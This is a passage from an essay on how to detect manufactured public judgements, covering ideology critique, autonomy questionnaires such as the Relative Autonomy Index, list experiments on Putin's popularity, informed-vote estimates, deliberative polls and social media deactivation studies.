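Bernard Williams's critical theory test does not require an investigator to know people's real interests or what they would think if fully informed. According to the test, people's acceptance of a power does not count in its favour if the same power produced the acceptance. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reconstructs the reasoning, which has roughly these steps:

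1. Start with what people believe about those in power, for example that the ruler deserves to rule.
2. Ask how they came to believe it, and who taught them.
3. Ask whether they have any way of checking their teachers' authority that does not rely on what the teachers told them.
4. If power turns out to be the only reason they accept the belief, they have no reason to go on accepting it.

The woman in the trained country believes in the ruler because her teachers told her to. She trusts the teachers because the ruler chose them, and she trusts his choice because she believes in him. The test shows that her belief is no evidence that he rules well, but it does not show that he rules badly.

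The test is hard to apply. Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, points out that someone might have accepted the regime even without the indoctrination. Whether they would have depends on which imagined history we compare with the real one, and Newey suspects that investigators will choose according to their own politics. Schools also use compulsion to teach Boyle's law about gases, and nobody thinks this discredits the law.

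Aytac objects that the test indicates domination where there is none. Suppose a ruler discriminates against one group, and everyone else comes to identify with him and accepts his rule for that reason alone. Their acceptance fails the test because his power produced it, but he used that power on other people. Similarly, when a police officer arrests an attacker, a neighbour may feel safe enough to walk home at night, but the officer has not coerced the neighbour. Aytac therefore adds the condition that the ruler must have exercised the power, directly or indirectly, over the people whose acceptance is in question.

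The extra condition makes sense in a theory of when a state dominates its subjects, but it is less suited to finding out whether people's judgements are their own. The insiders' approval still comes from the ruler's treatment of a third party, not from any merit in his rule, and Aytac agrees that they have formed their belief badly.

In *Ideology Critique without Morality*, Aytac and Rossi (2023) ask how far anyone should trust the source of a belief, and leave aside the question of domination. They compare a power that justifies itself to a scholar who referees her own manuscript. She may be its best critic, but an editor would be reckless to rely on her report. People tend to believe what suits their own group, and a powerful group can spread such beliefs to everyone else and protect them from challenge. On this account, a widespread belief is suspect if a hierarchy explains why it is widespread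 and the belief's survival helps preserve the social order that depends on that hierarchy.

This account can accommodate Boyle's law, because a pupil can eventually check it and it has no bearing on who should run the school. The account also allows for degrees, since the risk of distortion rises the more a belief depends on self-justifying power. *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell us About Politics?* (2025) restates the proposal in terms of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. An investigator could therefore compare the harvest reports of the trained country's broadcaster with rainfall records before deciding how far to trust its reports on the ruler's character.

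Aytac and Rossi concede that their test may discredit beliefs that support many states, companies and families. They regard this as a strength, but it is a drawback for measurement unless investigators report the degree of risk rather than a verdict.

Other critics doubt that anyone can criticise power without relying on morality. Sleat's *Against realist ideology critique* (2025) argues that the whole attempt is misguided. Ulrich's *Ideology and suffering* (2025) argues that its defenders struggle to explain what prompts them to criticise self-justifying power. These objections matter for condemning the ruler, but a researcher can assess how strong a survey answer is as evidence without condemning him.

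A more troubling objection is that liberal societies also teach people to approve of them. Srinivasan's *Whistling a Thin Tune* discusses Williams's view that liberal ideas won historically, but not through an argument that supporters of the old monarchies would have accepted. Williams thought that people could still regard the liberal outlook as their own, because the same history had made both them and it. The woman in the trained country could likewise say that the ruler's schools made both her and her outlook. The difference between the two countries therefore has to lie in whether the source of people's views gains from being believed and whether people can check it against other sources, rather than in whether those views have a contingent history.

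### A school, a broadcaster and an app

State schools in the open country teach that elections there are fair. The state gains from this belief, and the law compels children to attend, so the lesson deserves suspicion. But pupils can later hear from losing candidates, foreign observers and journalists, all of whom would gain from exposing a fraud, so power is then not the only reason they accept the lesson. On Zaller's definition, the lesson is harmless if the elections are fair. Aytac and Rossi's account does not depend on whether they are fair, since people can hold a true belief without good grounds for it.

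A media monopoly raises different problems depending on how it arose. If the state closed the rival channels, Aytac would say that the state indirectly coerces viewers by depriving them of information it keeps for itself. If the channel won its whole audience by showing the best football, it can still change the outcome of the airport vote, but nobody coerced anyone, so Williams's test, at least in the form that mentions coercive power, does not clearly apply.

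The accounts also apply to different beliefs. Aytac and Rossi would be suspicious of the viewers' belief that a single channel does no harm, because it protects the channel. They would have less to say about the viewers' belief about the airport, unless the owner's position depended on it. Zaller's definition covers both beliefs. None of these tests will reveal much if the channel never mentions that it could be broken up, because viewers may then have no belief about this to examine. Lukes's account of agendas suits that case better.

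Suppose most adults use an app to look things up, including whether the app itself is safe, accurate and fairly run. They like it, and nobody makes them use it. They can always switch to a competitor, as Hayek might point out, but competition protects them less than he assumed if they learn about the competitors from the app.

Some of what users believe about the app is justified because they can check it. Aytac and Rossi defend people's trust in doctors because patients can see the results and compare them with those of faith healers. Users can also see whether the app finds the right train. But they cannot tell from using it whether it has shifted their opinions or what it left out. For that they depend on a source that benefits from a reassuring answer, even if the answer is true and the app's designers are sincere. A high approval rating is therefore good evidence that the app is convenient,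 but poor evidence that it does not interfere with people's judgement. An outside audit would improve the evidence, as long as users did not hear about it only from the app.

### A definition for populations

These cases suggest the following definition. A population's verdict is manufactured if and only if:

- without the influence of one source, or of several acting together, the population would have reached a different verdict or none; and
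- the influence would have produced much the same verdict even if there had been no good reasons for it.

"Influence" here includes control over which questions and options people hear about. The chairman's order of voting meets both conditions, because it would have led to a vote for the houses regardless of their merits. The channel that truthfully reported the old airport's dangers fails the second condition if it would have reported that the airport was safe had that been true.

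The definition applies to the collective verdict, which can be manufactured even when most of the individual judgements behind it are not. One channel may manufacture the result of a close referendum by changing only 2% of the votes. Conversely, a ruler may manufacture most people's approval of him in a country where a majority would have approved without his influence. An investigator should therefore report on both the verdict and the individual judgements. Sources that work together have to count as one. Otherwise the ruler could avoid meeting the first condition by pointing out that his schools would have been enough without his broadcaster.

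The first condition is either met or not met in a referendum, but for an average rating it is a matter of degree. By the simple rule for the ladder question, people in the trained country would rate their lives at 3.5 rather than 7 if they could picture the same best life as people in the open country. If the schools and the censors account for the whole difference, they have manufactured 3.5 points of the score.

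The second condition is also a matter of degree, because most campaigns mix reasons with repetition. Four other factors vary by degree too: the number of people affected, the concentration of sources, how much the source gains from the verdict, and how well it can shield the verdict from challenge. Investigators can often measure the last three without questioning the population. These three factors show where someone could manufacture a verdict, but not that anyone has.

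## Measuring autonomy by asking people

To find out whether anyone has manufactured a population's judgements, an investigator also needs evidence about the people themselves, and a questionnaire is the cheapest way to get it. Asking people directly whether their values are their own would be little use in the trained country, where nearly everyone would say yes. Psychologists have therefore tried the less direct approach of asking people why they do things.

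### From outside pressure to conviction

The approach comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people act autonomously when they fully endorse what they are doing. A woman might sweep her floor from any of five kinds of motivation, which run from the least autonomous to the most:

- external: her mother-in-law will scold her if she doesn't;
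- introjected: she would feel guilty, or the neighbours would think badly of her;
- identified: she thinks that dirt makes children ill;
- integrated: a clean home fits with everything else she values; and
- intrinsic: she enjoys sweeping.

External and introjected motives count as controlled, and the other three as autonomous. A person can be autonomous in this sense while depending on other people, as long as she does so willingly. Like Frankfurt's theory, this definition concerns a person's present attitude to her motives, not where they came from.

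### The Relative Autonomy Index

The Relative Autonomy Index turns this ordering into a number for one area of life at a time. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women’s Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, applied it to eight areas: housework, having paid work, not having it, making major household purchases, not making them, belonging to groups, not belonging to any, and feeding infants. EMERGE's *Relative Autonomy Index (RAI)*, a page in a University of California collection of empowerment measures, lists all 72 statements. The nine about housework are, in slightly shortened form:

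| Subscale | "I do housework..." | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| External | because I'd get in trouble otherwise; for a reward or benefit; because others tell me to; so that nobody gets mad at me | −2 |
| Introjected | so that others don't think poorly of me | −1 |
| Autonomous | because it is valuable; because I think it right, whatever others think; because I enjoy it; because it matters to me personally | +3 |

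EMERGE's page lists the autonomous statements under the introjected heading in seven of the eight areas. Anyone who scored a survey by those headings would count enjoyment of housework as a sign of pressure.

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researcher averages the ratings within each subscale and combines the averages:

index = 3 × autonomous − 2 × external − 1 × introjected

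The highest possible score is 12 − 2 − 1 = 9, and the lowest is 3 − 8 − 4 = −9. Because the weights add up to zero, someone who agrees equally with every statement scores 0.

Vaz and colleagues give the example of Miriam, who works in a factory. She finds the work dangerous and boring, but she needs the salary and her family pushed her to take the job. She strongly agrees with the external reasons (4), agrees that she does it to please others (3), and strongly disagrees with the autonomous reasons (1). Her score is 3 − 8 − 3 = −8.

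It is debatable whether a salary is a form of pressure. In Chad, answers to the statement about rewards correlated positively with the autonomous answers in several areas, including employment and group membership, so the researchers left that statement out of the scores for those areas.

### A perfect score for an implanted conviction

Suppose an interviewer in the trained country asks people why they live in one room. The woman with the small flat feels no threat and no guilt, and she thinks that living this way is right whatever anyone else thinks. Her neighbour would love a second room but is afraid that someone will report him. A third resident never quite believed the lessons about greed, but feels ashamed whenever he wants more. They might answer as follows:

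| Respondent | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The convinced woman | 1 | 1 | 4 | +9 |
| Her frightened neighbour | 4 | 4 | 1 | −9 |
| The ashamed man | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The woman gets the highest possible score because her training succeeded completely. If the schools convinced half the population and left the other half as frightened as her neighbour, the average would be 0. If the schools convinced 90% instead, the average would rise to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2. A government could therefore raise its country's autonomy score by indoctrinating people more thoroughly.

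A self-determination theorist could reply that an implanted conviction would clash with the rest of a person's values, so she would not fully endorse it. That may be true of someone who converted last month, but the woman's schools shaped her other values too. The questionnaire also does not test whether a reason fits with a person's other values.

The problem matters in practice because evaluators have used the index to judge community health programmes in India and Nepal, according to *The long-term impact of community mobilisation through participatory women's groups*. Persuading wives to love housework would raise their scores just as surely as stopping their in-laws from scolding them.

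As the ashamed man's score shows, training that leaves people feeling guilty without convincing them lowers their scores on the index, even when nobody threatens them.

### Chad

In 2012, interviewers in Chad questioned 6,232 women and 3,365 men aged 15 or older, in a nationally representative sample of 4,426 households. Vaz and colleagues first checked whether answers within each subscale were consistent, using the usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for most subscales, which is acceptable or good. It was lower for household purchases, where all three subscales were unreliable.

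The answers did not separate external from introjected motives. Chadian wives may not distinguish fear of their family's anger from fear of its low opinion, or the translation may have blurred the difference. The researchers could not tell which, and merged the two subscales into one with a weight of −3. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.95 or more.

According to the paper's summary, women had less autonomous motivation than men in all eight areas, but the detailed results support this for only six. Interviewers asked only women about feeding infants, and women and men scored about the same on making major purchases. The gaps were largest for housework and paid work. Part of the difference may come from position in the household, because all the men were heads of households and most of the women were not. Women who headed households scored higher than other women on housework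 and paid work.

Women in Muslim households also reported less autonomy in several areas, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for region, age, education and other characteristics. The scores are based on the reasons the women gave, but the survey cannot show that religion caused the difference.

People with more autonomous motives were not more satisfied with their lives. Women who scored higher on autonomy in housework or group membership were slightly less satisfied. In most areas, women's autonomy scores rose with their satisfaction with free choice and control over their lives. But the correlations were no higher than 0.10, so one measure accounted for at most 1% of the variation in the other.

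Vaz and colleagues conclude that the index provides information that wellbeing questions do not. The weak correlations fit this conclusion, but they could also result from a lot of random error in the index. Education is no substitute for the index either, since it had no clear relation to women's scores. In *Measuring Autonomy*, Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2013) likewise found that age, education and income were poor stand-ins for autonomy in Bangladesh.

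One result from Chad suggests that people's autonomy scores can rise because they have adapted to their circumstances. Among men without paid work, those who gave more autonomous reasons for not working were less satisfied with their lives and their dignity. The researchers suggest that these men had been out of work longer and had got used to it. If so, they resemble Elster's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, except that adapting did not make them content.

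### Delhi

*Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta, 2026) adapted the index for well-off women in Delhi. In 2018, the research team surveyed 600 households, interviewing married women aged 18 to 49 who had finished school and whose households earned at least 75,000 rupees a month. The new version added questions about living with in-laws, asking permission to go out, and "kitty parties", which are monthly savings clubs for women.

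The Delhi scores are not comparable with those from Chad. Delhi respondents used a five-point scale, and the weights were −3, −2 and +3. These weights give a range from −22 to +10 when applied to subscale averages. Someone who strongly agreed with every statement would score −10 in Delhi but 0 in Chad.

The answers were consistent, with an alpha of 0.85 for the whole index, and they separated into the three kinds of motivation that the theory predicts. The team also re-interviewed 200 women and found canonical correlations of at least 0.90 between the two rounds. Canonical correlations weight the answers to produce the closest possible match, so they make the index look more stable than ordinary correlations would.

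Unlike in Chad, women with higher scores reported greater wellbeing, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and employment. But the wellbeing measure included statements such as "I don't feel pressured in my life", so it partly measured the same thing as the index. The correlations with satisfaction alone, which are more informative, were 0.36 for paid work and 0.37 for having children, but close to zero for living with in-laws and asking permission to go out. Felt pressure may matter more to satisfaction once people have enough money, though the two surveys also used different questions and scoring, which could explain why their results differed.

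Longer interviews with some of the women suggest why it is hard to interpret a woman's report that she feels little pressure. One woman had wanted a job, but her in-laws would not let her work after she had a baby, and she called this a major cause of her frustration. Another said she did not need permission for anything, because she never did anything that made her husband uncomfortable. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta see frustration as a sign that a woman is aware of her lack of autonomy. On that view, a programme that made women more aware might lower their scores at first, as Nussbaum's programme made the village women less content.

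### Autonomy as a personality trait

Weinstein, Przybylski and Ryan (2012), in *The index of autonomous functioning*, measure how autonomous a person is in general. Their questionnaire has 15 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all true) to 5 (completely true), in three subscales of five:

- authorship, such as "My actions are congruent with who I really am";
- interest-taking, such as "I like to investigate my feelings"; and
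- susceptibility to control, such as "I believe certain things so that others will like me".

The total is the average for authorship plus the average for interest-taking, minus the average for susceptibility to control. It ranges from −3 to 9 and averaged about 5 in their samples. The woman in the trained country might rate herself 5 on authorship, 2 on interest-taking and 1 on control, for a total of 6. She would score as more autonomous than the typical participant, even though she has never wondered where her values came from.

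The researchers developed and tested the index in seven studies. In the first, they used the answers of 1,432 people to cut 198 candidate statements to 15, and confirmed the three-part structure with another 1,005 people. The next three studies compared the index with other questionnaires, in samples of 91, 115 and 160 students. In two more, 342 adults and 132 students kept diaries for a week, and high scorers reported better moods and more freely chosen activities. In the last, 190 students solved word puzzles in pairs and then pulled up chairs to talk to the experimenter. High scorers sat closer to their partners. This is one of the few results that do not depend on what people said about themselves.

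Total scores correlated at 0.45 with life satisfaction and 0.39 with positive feelings. These figures allow a rough estimate of how well felt autonomy predicts life satisfaction beyond pleasant feelings. If r is the correlation between positive feelings and life satisfaction, the correlation that remains when positive feelings are held constant is:

remaining correlation = (0.45 − 0.39r) ÷ √((1 − 0.39²)(1 − r²))

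If r is 0.5, the result is 0.32, and if r is 0.7, it is 0.27. Either way, pleasant feelings explain only part of the link, at least among these students.

The result doesn't show that autonomy makes people satisfied. Autonomy scores also correlated at 0.33 with a tendency to give self-flattering answers. Weinstein and colleagues corrected for this tendency when they studied outcomes such as helpfulness, but not in the study that measured life satisfaction. Interest-taking, the subscale closest to critical reflection, correlated at only 0.18 with life satisfaction, compared with 0.39 for authorship.

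### A single question about freedom

International surveys have room for only one question about autonomy. The Gallup World Poll asks people whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. The World Values Survey asks how much freedom of choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out, on a scale from 1 to 10. Experts use a sense of freedom as one of the factors to explain why people in some countries rate their lives higher than people in others (IISD, 2026).

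Answers to the question on freedom and control predict wellbeing. *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters* (2026) used machine learning to find which survey answers best predicted the wellbeing of parents whose children had left home. The question was among the most consistently selected predictors of life satisfaction, and it also predicted happiness, where only health had a larger coefficient. Because it predicts both, the study does not show how much the question explains beyond pleasant feelings. People who like to give high numbers will also tend to give them on both the freedom question and the wellbeing questions.

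Gallup's wording has the same weakness as the ladder question, because people who want little freedom can be satisfied with little. The World Values Survey asks about the amount of freedom, which is better, but people still have to decide what counts as a lot. Answers to both questions also reflect obstacles that have nothing to do with manipulation. A man with a painful illness may have little control over his life even though nobody has manipulated his judgements.

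### Words, standards and moods

Translation can change what a questionnaire measures. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women’s Empowerment*, tested the Relative Autonomy Index in rural Nepal and asked some women to explain their answers aloud. Maithili, the local language, has two words for "enjoy". Women vigorously denied enjoying their work when interviewers used the word that suggests fun, but readily agreed when they used the one that suggests general goodness. Nobody understood the word for "valuable", and its replacement meant "necessary". One woman explained doing the right thing as obeying her guardian, so her answer to a statement designed to detect personal conviction reflected obedience instead.

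Differences between interviewers also accounted for about 20% of the variation in index scores. Women had lower scores when other members of the household were present, perhaps because they felt the pressure they were describing. Interviewing people alone and randomly assigning households to interviewers would help.

According to the theory, women who feel more outside pressure should report less personal conviction. In Nepal, women who reported more pressure also tended to report more conviction, with a correlation of 0.64. Educated, wealthy and high-caste women reported less of both. Gram and colleagues suggest that some women had adapted to their circumstances, and that high scores for conviction "may reflect internalized oppression". Some women may also have agreed with whatever the interviewer read out. The share who agreed with all or nearly all of the statements about housework ranged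 from 0% to 70%, depending on the interviewer. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for who did the interviewing, but this would not remove the effect of a woman's own habit of agreeing.

People also judge their freedom against different standards. A woman whose sisters need permission to visit a doctor may feel free if she can go alone, while a woman whose friends travel abroad may feel confined by the same life. Vaz and colleagues suspect that limited aspirations may affect answers to the ladder question about power over one's life, which could explain why those answers had no relation to autonomy scores in Chad. Asking about specific reasons for specific actions reduces this problem, but people still differ in what they mean by "strongly agree".

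Short-lived moods seem to be a smaller problem for questionnaires with many statements. When Weinstein and colleagues tested students three times over six months, the agreement between their scores was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But stable scores could also reflect a lasting temperament, and outgoing students did score higher. A bad day is more likely to distort the answer to a single question about freedom, because there are no other answers to average it with.

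### Feeling free and being free

Someone can have power without wanting it, or feel free without having much power. *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement* distinguishes survey questions about who makes decisions, which concern a woman's objective interests, from the Relative Autonomy Index, which concerns her interests as she sees them. Oshana would want questions about who makes decisions, while Frankfurt would want questions about how the woman sees her own interests.

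Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta compared felt autonomy with women's circumstances. Only 24% of the women had gone out without family supervision, other than for work, in the previous six months. Women with more access to money, property and other resources tended to score slightly lower on the autonomy index, with a correlation of −0.21. Their measure of family circumstances is harder to interpret because it treats quarrels with a husband as a sign of a freer household, while a quarrel may show either that a wife can speak her mind or that her husband will not let her.

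Questionnaires can also ask people whether they hide what they think. *Self-expression can be authentic or inauthentic, with differential outcomes for well-being* (Al-Khouja, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) found that authentic and inauthentic self-expression are separate tendencies, so a person may often do both. People who expressed themselves inauthentically felt less autonomous and had more negative feelings. Such questions could identify people who conform in public but disagree in private, if those people trust the interviewer.

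All these questionnaires measure felt pressure, with varying success. A person who sincerely reports acting from fear or guilt reveals something important that a life satisfaction score might miss. A low autonomy score is therefore better evidence that someone lacks autonomy than a high score is that they have it. If felt pressure in the trained country fell from one year to the next, the ruler might have relaxed the rules or the schools might have become more effective. Court records and textbooks could help show which had happened, but more interviews of the same kind could not.

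## Measuring influence by comparing what people judge under different conditions

Interviews can reveal more if the investigator varies the conditions in which people answer. One group might answer a question openly and another in a way that nobody can trace. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can estimate the effect of the change:

effect = average answer with the change − average answer without it

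The method tests whether a judgement survives the change. What its survival or collapse means depends on what the investigator changed.

| What changes | If the answer changes too | If the answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Some people were hiding what they think | They probably mean it, whoever taught it to them |
| Information | It depended partly on not knowing something | Ignorance of those facts does not explain it |
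| Discussion | It depended partly on not having considered other views | It withstood the arguments people heard |
| Removal of an influence | The influence was keeping it in place | The influence had no effect, or a lasting one |
| Disclosure of an influence | The influence worked only while people did not understand it | People accept the influence, or cannot undo its effect |

### How much answers change on their own

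People also change their answers when nobody has tried to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how often this happens when people choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions, about two days apart. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them.

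People departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly balanced.

These figures indicate how often answers would change in a before-and-after study even without any influence. If each answer departs from a person's usual one with probability q, independently of the others, then two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 11% when q is 6%, and 32% when q is 20%. An investigator who interviewed people before and after a political broadcast might find that nearly a third had changed their answers, even if none of them had watched it. Investigators can account for this by having a second group answer twice without the broadcast.

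Random errors pull an average towards the middle, so they don't cancel out completely. Suppose 80% of people would usually say yes. If everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 6% of the time, 76% will say yes, but if they do so 20% of the time, only 68% will. A tiring or confusing questionnaire could therefore seem to reduce support by 8 points without changing anyone's opinion.

Some of the instability in the kidney study may reflect changes in how participants made their choices rather than noise. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices were also hypothetical and unfamiliar, so the 6–20% range may not apply to how people rate their own lives. Each study therefore needs to repeat some of its own questions.

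### Anonymity

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's wants under perceived public pressure. In the trained country, the frightened man who longs for a second room falsifies his preference when he tells an interviewer that one room is enough.

List experiments estimate how common falsification is without asking anyone to reveal a dangerous opinion. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe how they used one in Russia in January 2015, with about 1,600 respondents:

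1. They divided the respondents into two groups at random.
2. They showed one group a list of three politicians, and the other group the same list plus Vladimir Putin.
3. They asked people how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones.
4. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. The averages were 1.92 with Putin on the list and 1.11 without him, a difference of 0.81.

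This implies that 81% of people supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. List estimates are imprecise because the answers also depend on people's opinions of the other politicians. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, compared with 2 for the direct question. The list also doesn't give everyone anonymity, since anyone who supports all four politicians reveals that they support Putin.

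The subtraction relies on two assumptions, which *Hidden Topics* (2026) states in adapting the method to study AI models. The extra item must not affect how people answer about the other items, and people must report their totals truthfully. When Frye and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found evidence that something was wrong with the totals. In June 2021, 69% of respondents said directly that they supported Putin, but the estimates from the lists were 46% and 48%. Fear may not explain this gap, because the lists also produced lower estimates of support for people whom Russians could safely praise or criticise. Support for the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, was 61% when people were asked directly and 39% when estimated from the lists.

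Frye and colleagues attribute such gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they measured it with two kinds of list, using the Cuban leader Fidel Castro as a placebo:

| | Putin | Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 84% | 54% |
| List of political leaders | 63% | 40% |
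| List of everyday statements | 55% | 23% |

If deflation affects both men's figures equally, we can correct Putin's by adding the drop in Castro's. This gives 63 + 14 = 77% for the first kind of list and 55 + 31 = 86% for the second. Only the first correction leaves room for some falsification, though both have wide margins of error. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but they cannot rule out some false answers. Without the placebo, they might have reported that a fifth or more of Russians were lying to pollsters.

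List experiments in China have also produced different results. According to *Making the List*, a face-to-face national survey found that distrust of the central government was 4 points higher in a list experiment than when people were asked directly. Two studies with online samples found gaps of 25 and 28 points for distrust of national leaders or lack of confidence in the government. People who answer online may differ from the rest of the population, and they may feel more or less watched than people interviewed at home.

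Even a perfect list experiment would not detect a manufactured judgement that people sincerely hold. In a country with heavy propaganda, a small gap could therefore mean either that people are free to disagree or that the propaganda worked.

### Information

Political scientists including Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus have estimated how a whole population would judge if everyone were well informed. The method compares informed and uninformed people who are otherwise alike. Suppose a survey of 1,000 voters asks about a new airport and includes a quiz on public affairs. The numbers are invented:

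| | Informed voters who want the airport | Uninformed voters who want it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates | 50 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
| Graduates | 60 of 200 | 80 of 200 |

Of the 1,000 voters, 490 (49%) want the airport. Among the 300 informed voters, 110 (37%) want it, but this group has a larger share of graduates, who are less keen on the airport whatever they know. A fairer estimate leaves people's education as it is and assumes that uninformed voters would decide as informed voters with the same education do. Support would then be 50% among the 600 non-graduates and 30% among the 400 graduates, or 420 voters (42%) in total. The estimated effect of information is therefore a drop of 7 percentage points.

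A regression makes the same comparison for many characteristics at once. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, applied one to the 2016 referendum in which Britain voted to leave the European Union. They used a survey of 2,067 people from the following year. First, they scored people's political knowledge on six questions and counted those who answered all six correctly, 26% of the sample, as fully informed. They then fitted an equation that predicts how people voted. In simplified form, it is:

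log-odds of voting Leave = a + b × informed + c × age + d × education + ...

Writing the probability as log-odds keeps the prediction between 0% and 100%. "Informed" is 1 for people who answered every question correctly and 0 for everyone else, so b represents the difference information makes between people who match on everything else in the equation. The full version also includes gender, income, ethnicity, religion, class and marital status, and allows for people who did not vote.

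Next, they set "informed" to 1 for everyone, kept their other characteristics the same and calculated how each person would have voted. Support for Leave fell from 51.9% in the real result to 41.3% in the predicted one, which would have reversed the outcome. It fell to 42.2% when the equation also included the party each person supported.

This effect is large compared with those in earlier work. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels cites his 1996 study of the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which the popular vote differed from the estimated fully informed vote by an average of three points. The difference mostly favoured incumbent presidents and parties. He takes this as evidence that uninformed voters' errors don't cancel out.

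The main weakness is that b may include more than the effect of information. People who can answer six questions about politics may also be more interested in it, more trusting of officials or more comfortable with foreigners than others of the same age and education. If those traits make them vote Remain, teaching everyone else the answers would not change the result as much as the equation predicts. Well-informed people can also be wrong about the facts that matter. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He adds that such errors are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general.

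Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen argue that the will of the people is what they would want if informed, and that estimating it treats poorer citizens more equally, since privileged people tend to know more about politics. The argument is reasonable where voters share a goal but are mistaken about how to reach it, as when people who care about the environment choose the more damaging of two policies. But doing well on a civics quiz falls far short of being fully informed about a decision such as leaving the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen offer their estimate as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that giving voters the facts would change their minds.

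In the trained country, the method could even be misleading. The highest scorers in a quiz on public affairs would be the people who had paid the most attention to their teachers and the state broadcaster. An equation estimating what everyone would think if they scored as high would probably predict more gratitude to the ruler.

### Discussion

Researchers can inform people and then ask what they think, instead of calculating what informed people would think. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls for this purpose. Organisers survey a random sample of the population, send some of those surveyed balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. Participants then answer the same questions again. According to *Considered Opinions*, a deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think with more information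 and effort, whereas an ordinary poll shows what they already think, however little thought they have given it.

In a Europe-wide deliberative poll in 2007, organisers surveyed 3,500 people, and 362 of them took part in a weekend of discussion. According to openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy*, participants' knowledge scores at the end were 16% higher than those in the original survey, but they were already 10.9% higher when people arrived, before any discussion. Participants may have read in preparation, or the people who accepted the invitation may have known more to begin with. They were better educated than the full sample, and 57.7% had spent at least some time at university.

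Comparing the participants' final answers with their own first answers would solve part of this problem. It would still leave out the people who declined to come, who might have responded to the weekend differently. A stronger design would be to invite a random selection of the willing people and survey the rest at the same times.

It is also hard to tell which part of the weekend changes people's minds. They read, listen to experts, argue with strangers and know they will have to give their opinion again. A shy participant may be persuaded by a good argument or may give way to a confident neighbour, and would give the same answer on the final questionnaire in both cases. To separate the effects of reading and discussion, organisers could give some people only the briefing material and have others discuss the issue without it.

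*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the regression method with a deliberative poll on the same people. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of major policy areas. Their agreement supports the claim that informed and uninformed opinion differ, because the methods have different weaknesses. The regression may pick up effects of personality rather than knowledge, and the poll may pick up effects of social pressure rather than learning. However, the agreement does not show that either method measures the difference accurately.

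### Removal

In a removal experiment, researchers take an influence away and observe whether the judgement outlasts it. Political advertising is a simple case, because campaigns switch it on and off. In one study described by Bartels, a large advertising purchase in a Texas governor's race raised support for the candidate by seven points the next day, but two days later the effect had disappeared. Voters who had learned something important about the candidate would presumably have remembered it for longer.

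To study social media this way, researchers recruit users, pay a random half to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks, check that they have done so, and compare the two halves' opinions and wellbeing. If the people who left become less angry about politics, the platform was probably sustaining some of the anger. If nothing changes, the platform may never have affected them, or its effect may last longer than the experiment. Similarly, if a country's schools taught children a particular view of greed, closing the schools for a month would not change what a thirty-year-old who had attended them thinks about it.

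A less obvious weakness of these trials is that participants leave the platform while people around them keep using it, so they miss jokes and invitations and still hear users' opinions second-hand. The trials therefore measure life without the product while others have it, which may be very different from life in a world without the product.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether the price American college students put on leaving TikTok or Instagram depended on whether others left too. The students' answers in these experiments had real financial consequences. According to an early summary of the paper, users wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok and $47 to deactivate Instagram if everyone else stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 and $10 respectively for everyone in their network, including themselves, to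 leave.

For the average TikTok user, then, being the only one to leave is $59 worse than the present situation, while having everyone leave is $28 better. The two outcomes differ by $87, although the user's own account is closed in both. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, people without accounts would also have paid $67 for others to deactivate TikTok and $39 for others to deactivate Instagram.

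Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* describes the result as many students choosing to use platforms they wish did not exist. The early summary estimates that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users are worse off because the products exist. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports 60% and 46% from a 2024 version, so the shares depend on the analysis. College students may also be unusually afraid of missing out.

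The study shows that people's choices can be a poor guide to their judgement of a product. An economist who looked only at the $59 would conclude that a student is glad TikTok exists, when she would pay to be rid of it if others left too. Surveys of satisfaction with a widely used product should therefore ask people both whether they want it and whether they want everyone to have it. The study does not show that the platforms manipulated anyone. A student can understand why she keeps TikTok, and she would give a friend the same reason.

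### Disclosure

A disclosure experiment tells people about an influence while leaving it in place. It can apply a modest version of the philosophical disclosure test to real people, usually for a single choice rather than a lasting value.

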